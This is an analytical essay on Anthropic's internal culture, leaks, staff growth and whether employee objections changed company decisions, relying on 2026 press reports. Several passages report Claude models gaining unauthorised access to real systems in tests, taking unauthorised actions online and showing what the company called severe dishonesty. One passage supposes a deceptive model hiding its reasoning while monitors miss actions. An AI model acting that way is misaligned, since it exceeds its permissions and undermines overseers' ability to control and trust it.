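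The Washington Post reported on Anthropic's culture in the same month. Its reporters interviewed over a dozen people familiar with that culture, including several current or former employees, according to excerpts in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026).

The Post found that Amodei's essays, memos and talks had established beliefs that insiders treat as "obvious, urgent and righteous". The three it lists are that AI will inevitably surpass humans, that the United States has to hold back China's work on AI, and that Claude may be conscious.

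The first two beliefs could make it harder to argue for slowing down. If superhuman AI is inevitable, an engineer who wants Anthropic to stop has to explain what good that would do when someone else will build it anyway. If it is also vital to stay ahead of China, she has to explain why stopping wouldn't be dangerous. She may have good answers, but she has to give them before anyone discusses the model that worries her, while a colleague who wants to continue can take both beliefs for granted.

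But "treated as obvious" is the Post's judgement, and people can share an assumption without forbidding anyone to question it. The hundreds of employees who signed the July petition for tools to pace AI development evidently didn't think its speed was beyond human control.

A former employee who left in 2026 told the Post that people at Anthropic see themselves as putting on capes and being the responsible ones, and therefore think "it's responsible to acquire more power". Vendrov made a similar argument under his own name in October. The former employee isn't Vendrov, who worked there years earlier, but may have read his essay, so the two criticisms may not be independent.

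This person and others asked the Post not to name them, to avoid retaliation from the company. Anthropic can't fire someone who has already left, so a former employee presumably fears a legal dispute over confidentiality or damage to a career in a small industry. Their fear suggests that the company's written promises haven't reassured everyone, at least when the criticism is of Anthropic itself, though it doesn't show that Anthropic retaliates. Hubinger and the others who answered Coxon used their names, but they were mostly warning about AI rather than criticizing Anthropic.

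The Post also saw a screenshot of a text message in which an Anthropic hiring manager told a candidate, who didn't get the job, that the culture interview was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview". Palazzolo's report that researchers call the workforce "cultish" could have come from competitors, but this remark came from an Anthropic employee. The manager was probably joking, and joking about the cult to an outsider is not how a cult member would be likely to behave. Still, the joke makes sense only if the interview tests for belief as well as ability.

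Nolan published an article with five anonymous sources four days after Mills's. These reporters' source counts add up to more than forty, but some people may have spoken to more than one reporter, so the number of separate people may be smaller.

### Whose advice reaches Amodei

In August 2026, The Information published a profile of Amodei, *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic's Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* (Weinberg, Palazzolo and Efrati). It draws on a different mix of sources, including investors, former employees, people close to Amodei and seven people who worked with him at OpenAI.

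They disagree about how well he listens. One person close to him said employees can argue with him on Slack and he will respond "in good faith as a peer". But some investors complained that he doesn't seem to listen even to experienced technology leaders. Few of the people close to Anthropic whom the reporters interviewed could name any notable influence on him apart from his wife, his sister and the other founders.

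These accounts are consistent if Amodei replies to many people but few change his mind. Concerns would then often pass the second test and fail the third. However, the people interviewed may not know of every time a researcher persuaded him, since that could happen in a technical discussion that investors would not hear about.

The investors' complaint is also weak evidence about safety. Some of them wanted Amodei to promote less regulation, and one fund manager wished he would "stop scaring everyone". If Amodei ignored that advice, he could be protecting his staff's ability to talk about danger.

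In one case in the profile, rejecting an internal objection probably made the company safer. In 2025, researchers worried that the Claude 4 models could be especially good at developing bioweapons, so Anthropic built filters to flag conversations about them. The filters were expensive to run and often flagged harmless conversations. When the finance team complained that they were reducing the models' margins, Amodei replied that they were necessary for safety. The story seems to rest on one person's account, though Amodei has also publicly cited the company's biological safeguards as a costly choice. The story suggests that he has sometimes put safety ahead of money when his own staff objected to the cost.

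Senior executives compare Amodei to a lighthouse because whatever he pays attention to gets a lot of focus. In July, that was a team of economists estimating what would happen if AI began to automate invention. After their presentation, he told them their evaluation matched his existing thinking, which may simply mean that they agreed with him. The lighthouse comparison implies that a concern about a model could get a quick response one month and very little the next, depending on what had his attention.

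The profile also supports something that Coxon and Zarkesh later said in public. Some employees joke that Amodei has "Sama Derangement Syndrome", after Sam Altman's Twitter handle. Employees can evidently laugh about their chief executive's possible bias, at least with friends. The reporters heard the joke second-hand, from people who had spoken with the employees. But the profile came out before Coxon said there was perhaps "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI at Anthropic, so he wasn't the first to suggest that the company thinks too badly of its rival.

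Amodei had himself caused trouble as an insider at OpenAI. In 2019 the safety team he had led there prompted a delay of several months in a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, according to a former OpenAI leader. The team worried, wrongly as it turned out, that GPT-3, which OpenAI hadn't trained yet, could turn out to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms humans at most tasks. The profile has no comparable story of employees holding up a deal at Anthropic.

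Executives' private statements about their plans can also go out of date quickly. In August, when Anthropic had more than 3,000 employees, executives reportedly told people that they didn't intend to grow much beyond that number. By November the company had more than 5,000.

### A memo from 2022

Coxon said that senior people in AI choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express more fear in private. In previously unreported court records, the Post found a 2022 internal memo that helps to check this for Amodei. In the memo, he put the chance that AGI would lead to "the destruction or permanent stunting of humanity" at 20 to 30 percent and wrote that truly capable AI seemed "more powerful/dangerous than nuclear weapons".

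The memo has advantages over most leaks. Amodei wrote it when Anthropic was tiny and probably didn't expect a lawsuit to make it public years later. No employee chose it to embarrass or flatter him, although lawyers presumably had their own reasons for wanting it in the record.

In public he has given a range of 10% to 25%, and has spoken of a 25% chance that AI will go "really, really badly". The midpoint of the private range is 25%, compared with 17.5% for the public one. This modest difference may come from the wording, since humanity could be permanently stunted without dying out. He may also have changed his mind over the years.

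Amodei's private estimate was higher than his public one, which is more informative than the size of the gap. If he had been exaggerating the danger in public to attract attention or investment, we would expect his private estimate to be lower. This supports Hubinger and Thomas, who insisted that the fear inside Anthropic is real. It supports Coxon's point about milder public language only slightly, because a public figure of 25% is not reassuring.

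Even in a private memo, a founder may have motives besides candour. Telling a few dozen people that their work may decide humanity's future also gives them a reason to work very hard. Such a reason can keep someone in a job despite his doubts, as it did with Vendrov, who joined that year.

### The Pentagon memo

The other memo is angrier. In late February 2026, Anthropic's contract talks with the US Department of War broke down. Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the department insisted on the right to "any lawful use". OpenAI agreed to that language within hours, though it said existing law already made domestic surveillance unlawful.

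Amodei sent his staff a message that same day, which The Information obtained. He called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" and Altman's public statements "straight up lies", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*. He described OpenAI's supporters as "Twitter morons" and accused Altman of "dictator-style praise to Trump". In The Information's newsletter, Peers's *Anthropic CEO’s Candid Comments Imperil Chances of a Compromise* called the memo "no-holds-barred".

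The following Thursday, Amodei publicly apologised "for the tone". He said he had written the memo within hours of a chaotic series of announcements and that it didn't reflect his "careful or considered views". He also wrote that Anthropic and the Department of War had much more in common than they had differences.

The memo isn't necessarily a better guide to what Amodei thinks than the apology, since people sometimes write things in anger that they don't believe a week later. Some of what he wrote about the deal had a basis, since OpenAI later conceded that it had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and renegotiated parts of it. His insult to OpenAI's staff was harder to defend, because many of them had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's position. Several people who had sympathised with Anthropic criticised him for the insult.

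The memo supports Zarkesh's worry about rivals better than the example he chose. In it, the chief executive told the whole company that a competitor's employees were gullible. If an Anthropic engineer had read OpenAI's contract and thought its protections were reasonable, she could have replied in Amodei's notebook channel, but she would first have had to decide whether to defend people he had just called gullible.

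His manner was very different in October, when he publicly answered Nathan Calvin, a critic who investigates AI companies. Amodei wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't face harsh criticism almost every day. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled three of Calvin's nine complaints better, but defended its overall record. One of the three was about a letter to Congress on incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. The letter blamed a misconfiguration and played down misaligned goals, and Anthropic later walked it back.

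So Amodei's private writing isn't always the more useful guide. He conceded specific mistakes in his reply to Calvin, where anyone could check what he wrote, but conceded nothing in the memo. The memo does show what his staff hear when he is angry.

### Two public promises

Some of the company's public statements are hard to reconcile with each other. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei said Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its models, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe and will stay under human control. He called the statement unequivocal, and it includes no exception for what competitors do.

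Yet when Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause, Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that the company didn't feel "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" if its rivals were "blazing ahead". Weinberg and colleagues count the decision among the concessions Amodei has made to stay ahead.

An employee who thinks a release is premature can now quote Amodei's Times Square speech back to him, which could be quite effective in a notebook channel with thousands of readers. But she can't file a noncompliance report based on the speech, because those reports cover the Responsible Scaling Policy.

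### Why people leak

The leaked Pentagon memo is poor evidence that employees leak because they don't trust the company's own channels. It didn't reveal a safety problem that managers had ignored, and reporting it through Anthropic's formal process would have made no sense. Whoever passed it on may have been angry about the insults, or proud of Amodei for refusing the Pentagon's terms. Semafor wrote that the memo "would no doubt leak", and pointed out that everyone at the company already knew Amodei's view from his public protest.

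The New York Times published leaked internal Slack messages about another dispute with the government. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, according to the announcement quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, and Anthropic had to disable the models for all its customers. Foreign staff had a personal interest in the restrictions, which cut them off from models that some of them had probably helped to build.

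A leak that showed distrust of the internal routes for raising concerns might instead be a noncompliance report that the company had wrongly dismissed, or a series of unanswered messages to the Responsible Scaling Officer. No such document from Anthropic appears to have become public. The routes may work well enough that nobody needs to leak one, or people with such documents may be too frightened or too loyal to hand them over.

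The people who spoke to Mills are better evidence of distrust, because they described safety debates to a reporter while those debates were still going on. But they may have had another motive. Someone who believes that no company can slow down alone might talk to the press to pressure the whole industry or the government, without thinking that her own managers had refused to listen.

At OpenAI, Amodei often wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and gave colleagues printed copies, according to people who worked with him there. At Anthropic he writes long Slack messages to thousands of people, any of whom can take a screenshot. If he went back to paper, less would leak, and outsiders might mistake that for a more contented staff. He doesn't seem to have done so yet. Five months after the Pentagon memo leaked, Weinberg and colleagues still described his Vision Quest talks to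 staff as "frank".

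## When staff objected, did the company change course?

Amodei evidently answers criticism from his staff, but he can reply without changing a decision. One way to look for their influence is to take particular decisions and ask who objected, through which channel, how leaders responded, what changed, and what else could explain the change.

Five Anthropic decisions made between 2022 and 2026 are well enough known to check whether staff objections changed the company's course. No dated objection from a named employee appears to be public for any of them. Staff may still have objected, since most of the arguing would have happened on Slack or in meetings.

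### Holding back the first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it to the public until March 2023, four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed the release by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety properties and whether it wanted to "kick off a race". He thinks Anthropic could arguably have had ChatGPT's success. He said waiting had real commercial consequences but "set the culture of the company".

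Amodei says "we" throughout and doesn't mention anyone who pushed for the delay or argued against it. The company was tiny, and the leaders may have agreed with most of the staff. When Vendrov joined in October 2022, others had already made most of the deployment decisions.

The delay also fits what Amodei was telling outsiders about his strategy. Two early investors came away from talks with Anthropic's leaders believing that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. A writer who spoke to Amodei in late October 2022 understood that Anthropic would build very strong models for safety research but release only second-best ones. Zarkesh also recalls that the company was at first unsure about capabilities research. If this was the leaders' plan, they didn't need a worried employee to persuade them to delay Claude's release.

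Anthropic later said that it had chosen to use the early model for safety research, and had begun deploying Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. By that reasoning, the delay ended because other companies caught up, whether or not Anthropic had settled its doubts about safety.

In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus, which it said advanced the frontier. An outsider later asked several employees at a social event what had become of the earlier policy. Some said it had never been an explicit commitment, only what the company was generally trying to do at the time. He recalled that they found the discrepancy a bit odd and then changed the subject. People at a party may not want to argue about company strategy with a guest, so this is weak evidence of what they had asked their leaders at work.

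### Money from the Gulf

In July 2025 Amodei wrote a Slack memo to staff defending a decision to seek investment from the authoritarian governments of the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that people would accuse him of hypocrisy, because he had argued in an earlier essay that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world.

He also conceded that investors who might put money into future rounds have "some soft power", which makes their later demands harder to resist. He worried that Anthropic might have to agree to some of those demands to raise the largest possible sums. He proposed seeing how much it could raise without agreeing, which he thought was probably still many billions, and then holding firm if the investors asked for more.

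The memo is good evidence that Amodei explains unpopular decisions to his staff and includes arguments against his own position. He may have been answering objections that employees had already raised, or ones he expected. No employee's reply appears to be public, so we can't tell whether the staff accepted his reasoning or whether anyone persuaded him to set limits on what the investors could ask for.

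His plan to hold firm depends on him and others resisting the pressure they would later face. An employee who found that unconvincing could have said so in his notebook channel, but would have had little basis for filing a noncompliance report, since the RSP doesn't cover who owns the company's shares.

### Dropping the promise to pause

The February 2026 rewrite of the RSP is the hardest of the five decisions to reconcile with a culture that puts safety first. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quoted the new condition, under which Anthropic would delay developing or deploying a dangerous model as needed, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

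Amodei wrote in November that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months doesn't count as a significant lead, the promise to delay would seldom apply.

Kaplan cited the speed of Anthropic's rivals as a reason for the change, and Amodei later defended it as necessary for flexibility. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute and has long campaigned for AI regulation, told Axios that the companies had created this problem themselves. He argued that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

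Axios quoted no employee on either side, and it isn't publicly known how widely Anthropic consulted its staff before the rewrite. In March 2024, Hubinger had publicly described the company's strategy as writing commitments that would keep it from contributing to catastrophic risk, then scaling and deploying only within them. Anthropic removed part of that strategy in the rewrite, and he stayed. He may have argued against the change and lost, or he may have come to agree with Kaplan. Zarkesh was also on the staff at the time, but he criticized the change publicly only after he left.

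Anthropic had weakened the policy before with less notice. A critic of the company who compared successive versions found that the October 2023 version promised to manage plans and finances so that the company could afford to pause training. Anthropic dropped this promise in a later version and didn't include the removal in the list of changes. It also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level of danger before reaching the level below, and at first the only public notice was a forum comment by someone outside the company. Employees may have discussed both removals internally, but if they objected, they didn't get the promises restored.

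### Unauthorised actions during tests

Anthropic changed its explanation and its behaviour after several incidents in the summer of 2026. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cybersecurity tests. An outside company had built the tests and connected the models to the internet by mistake. The models were running without their normal cyber safeguards, which is standard for such tests. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and that the model had taken a series of unauthorised actions online.

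Twenty-two members of Congress then wrote to Anthropic to ask what safety protocols it had since put in place, according to The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). In a letter to Congress, the company wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The misconfiguration explains how Claude got online but not what it did there. Anthropic had a partial defence, because the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but this doesn't cover the British incident, in which nobody had misconfigured the connection.

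Anthropic told Greg Casar, one of the lawmakers who led the inquiry, that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the behaviour. Casar answered that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim while it withheld the logs. He also complained that Anthropic mentioned follow-up experiments but said very little about their results.

Anthropic's public explanation was franker than its letter. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on 31 August, blamed a failure of operational security and "two alignment issues": motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The post added that Anthropic had described both in earlier system cards, so people at the company already knew that its models had these tendencies.

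*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published on 9 September, disclosed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. Staff found the relevant transcripts in August while gathering material to share with METR. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity. In October it published a separate assessment of the British incident and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Amodei acknowledged that month that the company could have handled the letter to Congress better. It had already walked back the letter's wording.

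Nearly all the visible pressure behind this retreat came from outside the company. The British institute reported an incident that the misconfiguration couldn't explain, lawmakers demanded details, and the fourth case came to light because METR was going to look at the transcripts. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) write in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that in October the White House began requiring reports on AI incidents after Anthropic disclosed some involving government systems.

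Employees could still have played a part. The people who studied the transcripts presumably had a view about a letter that played down misaligned goals, and some may have told the people who wrote it that it was wrong. None appears to have said so publicly. The research may also have changed minds without anyone objecting.

### The pause in August

Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). It moved some teams to other work and required each to meet certain security criteria before returning to its previous role, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

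Anthropic's pause looks like a change of course. Earlier in August, the company had said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Days later OpenAI announced it was pausing some of its work, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* described the two companies as publicly diverging. By the end of the month Anthropic had disclosed a pause too. Its earlier statement and the pause may be compatible, since a company can believe its safeguards are good enough in principle and still stop some training to fix a particular failure. The pause may even have begun before Anthropic said none was required.

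Fortune (2026) came closest to crediting employees. After describing the July petition, it reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had paused training "partly in response to this". It's unclear whether "this" means the petition or the wider alarm about rogue models, which the article also describes.

The incidents themselves are a simpler and more likely explanation for the pause than the petition, which asked the government to act, not Anthropic. Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that both companies endorsed the petition, so it was hardly an objection to their leaders.

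Staff may have influenced the companies less directly. OpenAI had recently lost several senior safety staff, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of its researchers would have left if it hadn't paused. Anthropic's leaders could also have worried about losing researchers. If so, they might have paused before anybody complained, and outsiders would find no record of an objection.

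### Delaying the next model

Employees seem most likely to have influenced the most recent decision. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the files a thief would need to run it, and to improve its alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic had made it "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

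*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei would extend the delay if necessary. He also promised that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the company plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work.

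These steps address worries that Coxon and Mills's sources had voiced. Mills's article can't have caused the delay, because an Anthropic spokesperson mentioned the delay in it. But the internal debates she described could have been going on when the leaders made the decision.

No source says staff caused the delay. Amodei credits nobody on his staff, and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) names no employee who asked for it. He had himself called for a slowdown in September, so he may not have needed persuading. The decision also stayed within limits he had already set. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely.

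There is also some doubt about how much the delay set Anthropic back. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. StanislavKrym (2026) reposted the announcement on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader there asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the delay were a cover for racing ahead, an employee would blow the whistle.

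That reply is partly convincing, since many people at Anthropic would know what its computers were doing. But an employee would also have to know what the schedule was before the announcement and be willing to accuse the chief executive of misleading the public. Zarkesh's praise for the delay is weak evidence, because he had left months before it began.

Other circumstances made the delay easier. OpenAI's leaders wrote a few hours after Amodei that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model, so Anthropic was less likely to fall behind its main rival. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its share sale eleven days earlier, so it didn't urgently need a new product to attract money. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. A single day's rise can have many causes, but investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a disaster.

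Even so, this is the best evidence of the five that Anthropic will put caution ahead of speed when no accident has forced it to. Its February policy made a "significant lead" a condition of delaying, and the company may not have had one. Employees who wanted it to slow down got some of what they wanted, whether or not anyone had listened to them.

### Two fights over legislation

The influence of outside critics is much easier to trace than that of staff. In October 2026 the press published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating among congressional offices. Critics complained that the bill would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model.

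Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied publicly within days. He said the draft put ideas the company had already published into legislative language, and didn't include everything Anthropic wanted in law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that Cimino addressed specific concerns but missed the bill's central problem. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

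Six weeks later Amodei wrote that any federal bill should mainly set a floor and leave states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed. The original draft, the objections, the company's answer and its later position are all public, and the objections are by far the most likely cause of the change. Employees may have pressed the same point in private, but the public objections are enough to explain the change.

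Staff reportedly had more influence on an earlier bill. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a stricter safety law than the one it eventually passed. A critic of the company writes that its leaders at first tried to convince employees that a patchwork of state laws would be terrible and that they should support only federal regulation. After staff pushed back, Anthropic reduced its opposition and offered to support the bill if legislators amended it.

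If this is accurate, employees objected and the company at least partly gave way. But the critic doesn't name his sources or say who objected or when. Ordinary bargaining could also explain the shift, because offering conditional support is a good way to get amendments, and by the critic's own count Anthropic got most of the changes it asked for. He uses the story to criticize Anthropic, arguing that it behaved better than its rivals only because its employees made it, and that it kept trying to weaken the bill.

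### Amodei's list and Calvin's

The draft bill also led to a public argument about Anthropic's whole record. On 19 October Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote that the company was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei replied two days later by listing nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a cost to the business.

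Amodei's list, which Mowshowitz summarised, consists of:

- Anthropic's support for California's SB 53
- its strict biological safeguards, which rivals sometimes use as a selling point against it
- the delayed release of its Mythos models
- an essay on AI policy
- its dispute with the Department of War
- its support for export controls
- its refusal to sell to companies controlled from China
- its long risk reports and system cards
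- a contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

The Mythos delay is the most relevant to the third test, because the company held back a finished product. Amodei said Anthropic had the models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when stronger cyber safeguards were ready. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. He thinks Anthropic probably lost a good part of a several-month lead by waiting.

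Calvin's list describes a company that is speeding up:

- an in-house team designing chips
- deals for $500 billion worth of computing power
- the use of Claude to lead 26% of AI development tasks
- heavy spending of computing power on faster AI research
- the end of the commitments to pause
- a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on models used inside the company
- the letter to Congress
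- a remark that "you can't do safety from second place"
- the draft bill.

Amodei answered that the first four were ordinary business and predated the call to pace the frontier. He defended the policy changes and took responsibility for the letter, the remark and the draft bill.

Neither list is much evidence of staff influence. A company can make a costly safety decision because its chief executive wants to, a government is pressing it, or its employees insist. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's decisions were expensive but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic into several of them, sometimes in ways the public can't see. In the one case where an internal objection is on record, the finance team complained about the biological filters, and Amodei made the safer choice by overruling them.

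Calvin's list doesn't mention employees either. Many of them may have welcomed the chip team and the computing deals, because people at Anthropic widely believe that a careful company has to stay ahead. The company is more likely to have ignored objections about the pause commitments or the letter to Congress, but Calvin doesn't report any.

Amodei did describe one way people without formal authority can change what an AI company does. He wrote in his November essay that when candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If that is true of his rivals, it is probably true of Anthropic too, and an employee who might leave over a broken promise can influence the company without leaving. But this works only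 if her leaders believe she would go, and several thousand people stayed after the company dropped its commitments to pause.

### The cases compared

| Decision | Known internal objection and channel | Leaders' answer | What changed | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude, 2022 | None public | Unsure of its safety and wary of starting a race | Release about six months later | Leaders' own strategy |
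| Gulf investment, 2025 | None public; Amodei expected charges of hypocrisy | Slack memo conceding the risks | No known change | Not applicable |
| Commitments to pause, February 2026 | None public at the time | One-sided promises make little sense in a race | Company dropped them | Competition |
| Test incidents, summer 2026 | None public; July petition addressed the government | First blamed misconfiguration, later admitted alignment problems | Several weeks' pause in some training; letter walked back | The incidents, Congress, the UK institute, METR |
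| Next model's pretraining, November 2026 | Fears voiced to reporters; no known request for a delay | Wanted a higher standard of safety | Delay of at least six weeks | Amodei's own views; OpenAI's similar step |
| Draft AI bill, October 2026 (for contrast) | None public; outsiders objected openly | Wording was not precise enough | Amodei now wants states free to go further in most areas | Outside criticism is the likeliest cause |

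## Has growth in staff and revenue made concerns harder to raise?

Anthropic had about forty people when Vendrov joined in October 2022 and 5,300 at the end of September 2026. No published survey measures how willing its staff are to speak up or how that has changed, so outsiders can only look for indirect signs that growth has had an effect.

| Date | Employees | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | About 40 | Not known; Claude was not yet public |
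| Autumn 2023 | A couple of hundred | Not known |
| November 2024 | About 950 | Not known; $1.16 billion in the following half-year |
| Autumn 2025 | 1,600 | About $1.4 billion in the third quarter, $2.0 billion in the fourth |
| February 2026 | 2,500 | About $4.8 billion in the first quarter |
| September 2026 | 5,300 | $16.8 billion in the third quarter |
| November 2026 | More than 5,000 | Fourth quarter not yet reported |

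*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports the September headcount from the prospectus. Kate Jensen, Anthropic's head of the Americas, gave the figures for 2023 and 2025 in an interview for Salesforce, which owns Slack. According to Contrary Research, Amodei said in November 2024 that the team had grown from about 300 to 950 in less than a year, and that the company had then deliberately slowed hiring.

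Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the prospectus. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) also gives the half-year totals. Revenue for the previous three quarters can be calculated from the growth rates in *Understanding Anthropic* (Hobart, 2026). Anthropic gave investors the third-quarter figure in October.

Some of the headcounts are unreliable. Contrary Research also says that Anthropic's staff of 1,097 in 2025 was 471% larger than in 2022, which implies about 190 people in 2022. Vendrov's figure of forty fits better with Jensen's figure of a couple of hundred a year later. The Information's August figure of "more than 3,000" was probably out of date, because otherwise Anthropic would have hired about 2,000 people in eight weeks.

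At least 70% of Anthropic's staff in September 2026 had joined within the previous year or so. Over the same year, the company's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold. If an engineer wants to delay a launch by a week, the delay would cost only a fraction of the company's weekly revenue, but that revenue has grown from about $0.1 billion to about $1.3 billion.

Slowing down has also become more expensive because Anthropic has promised to buy so much computing power. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) cites commitments of $637 billion, including minimum payments that Anthropic owes however much capacity it uses. Many of its customers pay by usage and haven't made multi-year commitments, so if a delayed model led them to spend less, Anthropic would still owe those minimums.

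### How many people Amodei can answer

If Amodei personally answered ten employees every working day, he could have answered everyone at the company in four days in late 2022. It would now take him about two years.

This matters more for unusual worries than for common ones, because he can write one post to answer a question that 500 people share. An engineer who notices something odd in a log may be the only person who knows about it, and her message won't look important until somebody reads it carefully.

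The engineer also has to compete with more messages for attention. Jensen said that Slack had "a thousand different channels" when the company had 1,600 employees, and that "things can get really messy really fast" in a company growing so quickly. Jensen relied on Claude to summarise the channels. This probably helps executives follow far more of the company than they could by reading, but a summary has to leave things out and could easily omit a single odd log. If the concern is about Claude itself, the engineer may also wonder whether Claude is the right reader for it. Jensen used the tool to ask about customers, and no source describes a safety concern that was missed this way.

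Dario Amodei also leaves most of the company's organisation to Daniela Amodei, though he involves himself in major strategic questions such as whether to design chips, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of The Information's August profile. Someone who thinks a safety team is understaffed may therefore need to persuade her, or a manager several levels below her.

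As the staff has grown, he very likely answers a smaller share of messages than he used to. This is an inference, since nobody outside the company has counted the messages.

### Who is allowed to know

Compartmentalisation can stop a concern from forming. Suppose one team knows that a monitoring tool misses a fifth of the actions it should flag, and another knows that the next model has started to hide its reasoning. Each team might reasonably decide that its own problem is tolerable, but together the two problems mean that nobody is reliably watching a deceptive model. If neither team can read the other's channel, nobody can raise that concern, even if they are willing to speak up.

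Secrecy also weakens the objections people do raise. An executive can tell an engineer that she would agree with him if she had seen what he has seen, and she can't check whether he is right.

The evidence for this effect is better than for the other effects of growth because it comes from Anthropic itself. When the company narrowed access to unredacted risk reports in July 2026, it cited its growth as one reason. The 200 people guaranteed the full text could be less than 4% of the staff, though colleagues with regular clearance still learn a good deal from the lightly redacted version.

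Growth isn't the whole explanation, because Amodei evidently favoured restricting information long before he had thousands of employees. According to 凤凰网, he began pushing OpenAI in 2018 to check research for dangerous information before publishing it. Two people said that teams he led there made many of their Slack channels and code repositories private, at a time when OpenAI's staff usually shared their work with the whole company. This strained relations with colleagues outside his circle.

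He had some good reasons. A company with 5,300 employees has more people who could leak a method for making a bioweapon or be tricked into helping a thief. A small group with clearance may also argue more freely, because they worry less that someone will send a screenshot to a reporter.

### Why newcomers join

Citing one source, Axios reported in August that Amodei worried new employees were joining for the money and not the mission. *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* (Landymore, 2026) repeated the story, but nothing in the article supports its headline. The worry is plausible, since Anthropic pays very well and was about to sell shares.

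Nolan's 28 November article in Fortune is the fullest report on how growth has affected Anthropic's culture. She writes that most early employees came from the AI safety community, many of them through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to try to do the most good. Her five anonymous sources said the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

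A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had tried to create "a race to the top on safety", in which AI companies compete to be careful, and that "we remain true to our vision". The spokesperson restated the company's aims but didn't address whether growth had strained the culture.

The five sources' claim is modest, since "at times struggled" is much weaker than "lost". It is also plausible for a company where most people are new. But it doesn't show whether an engineer with a worry would have found it easier to speak up in 2023, because people can care less about safety on average without becoming more afraid to mention it.

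Jensen's interview gives a small example of how priorities can differ between parts of the company. She said she used to spend a lot of time talking to customers about the existential risk of AI, often because they were deciding whether to invest in it at all. "I think that's really gone away now," she said, adding that the conversations had become more fun. A salesperson who hears every day that customers have stopped worrying may find it harder to see why a launch should wait.

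Anthropic tries to select for people who share its mission. The Washington Post reported that even early recruits to back-office and policy roles had a culture interview, according to excerpts on Slashdot. Staff motives were already mixed in 2022, when one of Vendrov's teammates said that some people were there because they liked the technology.

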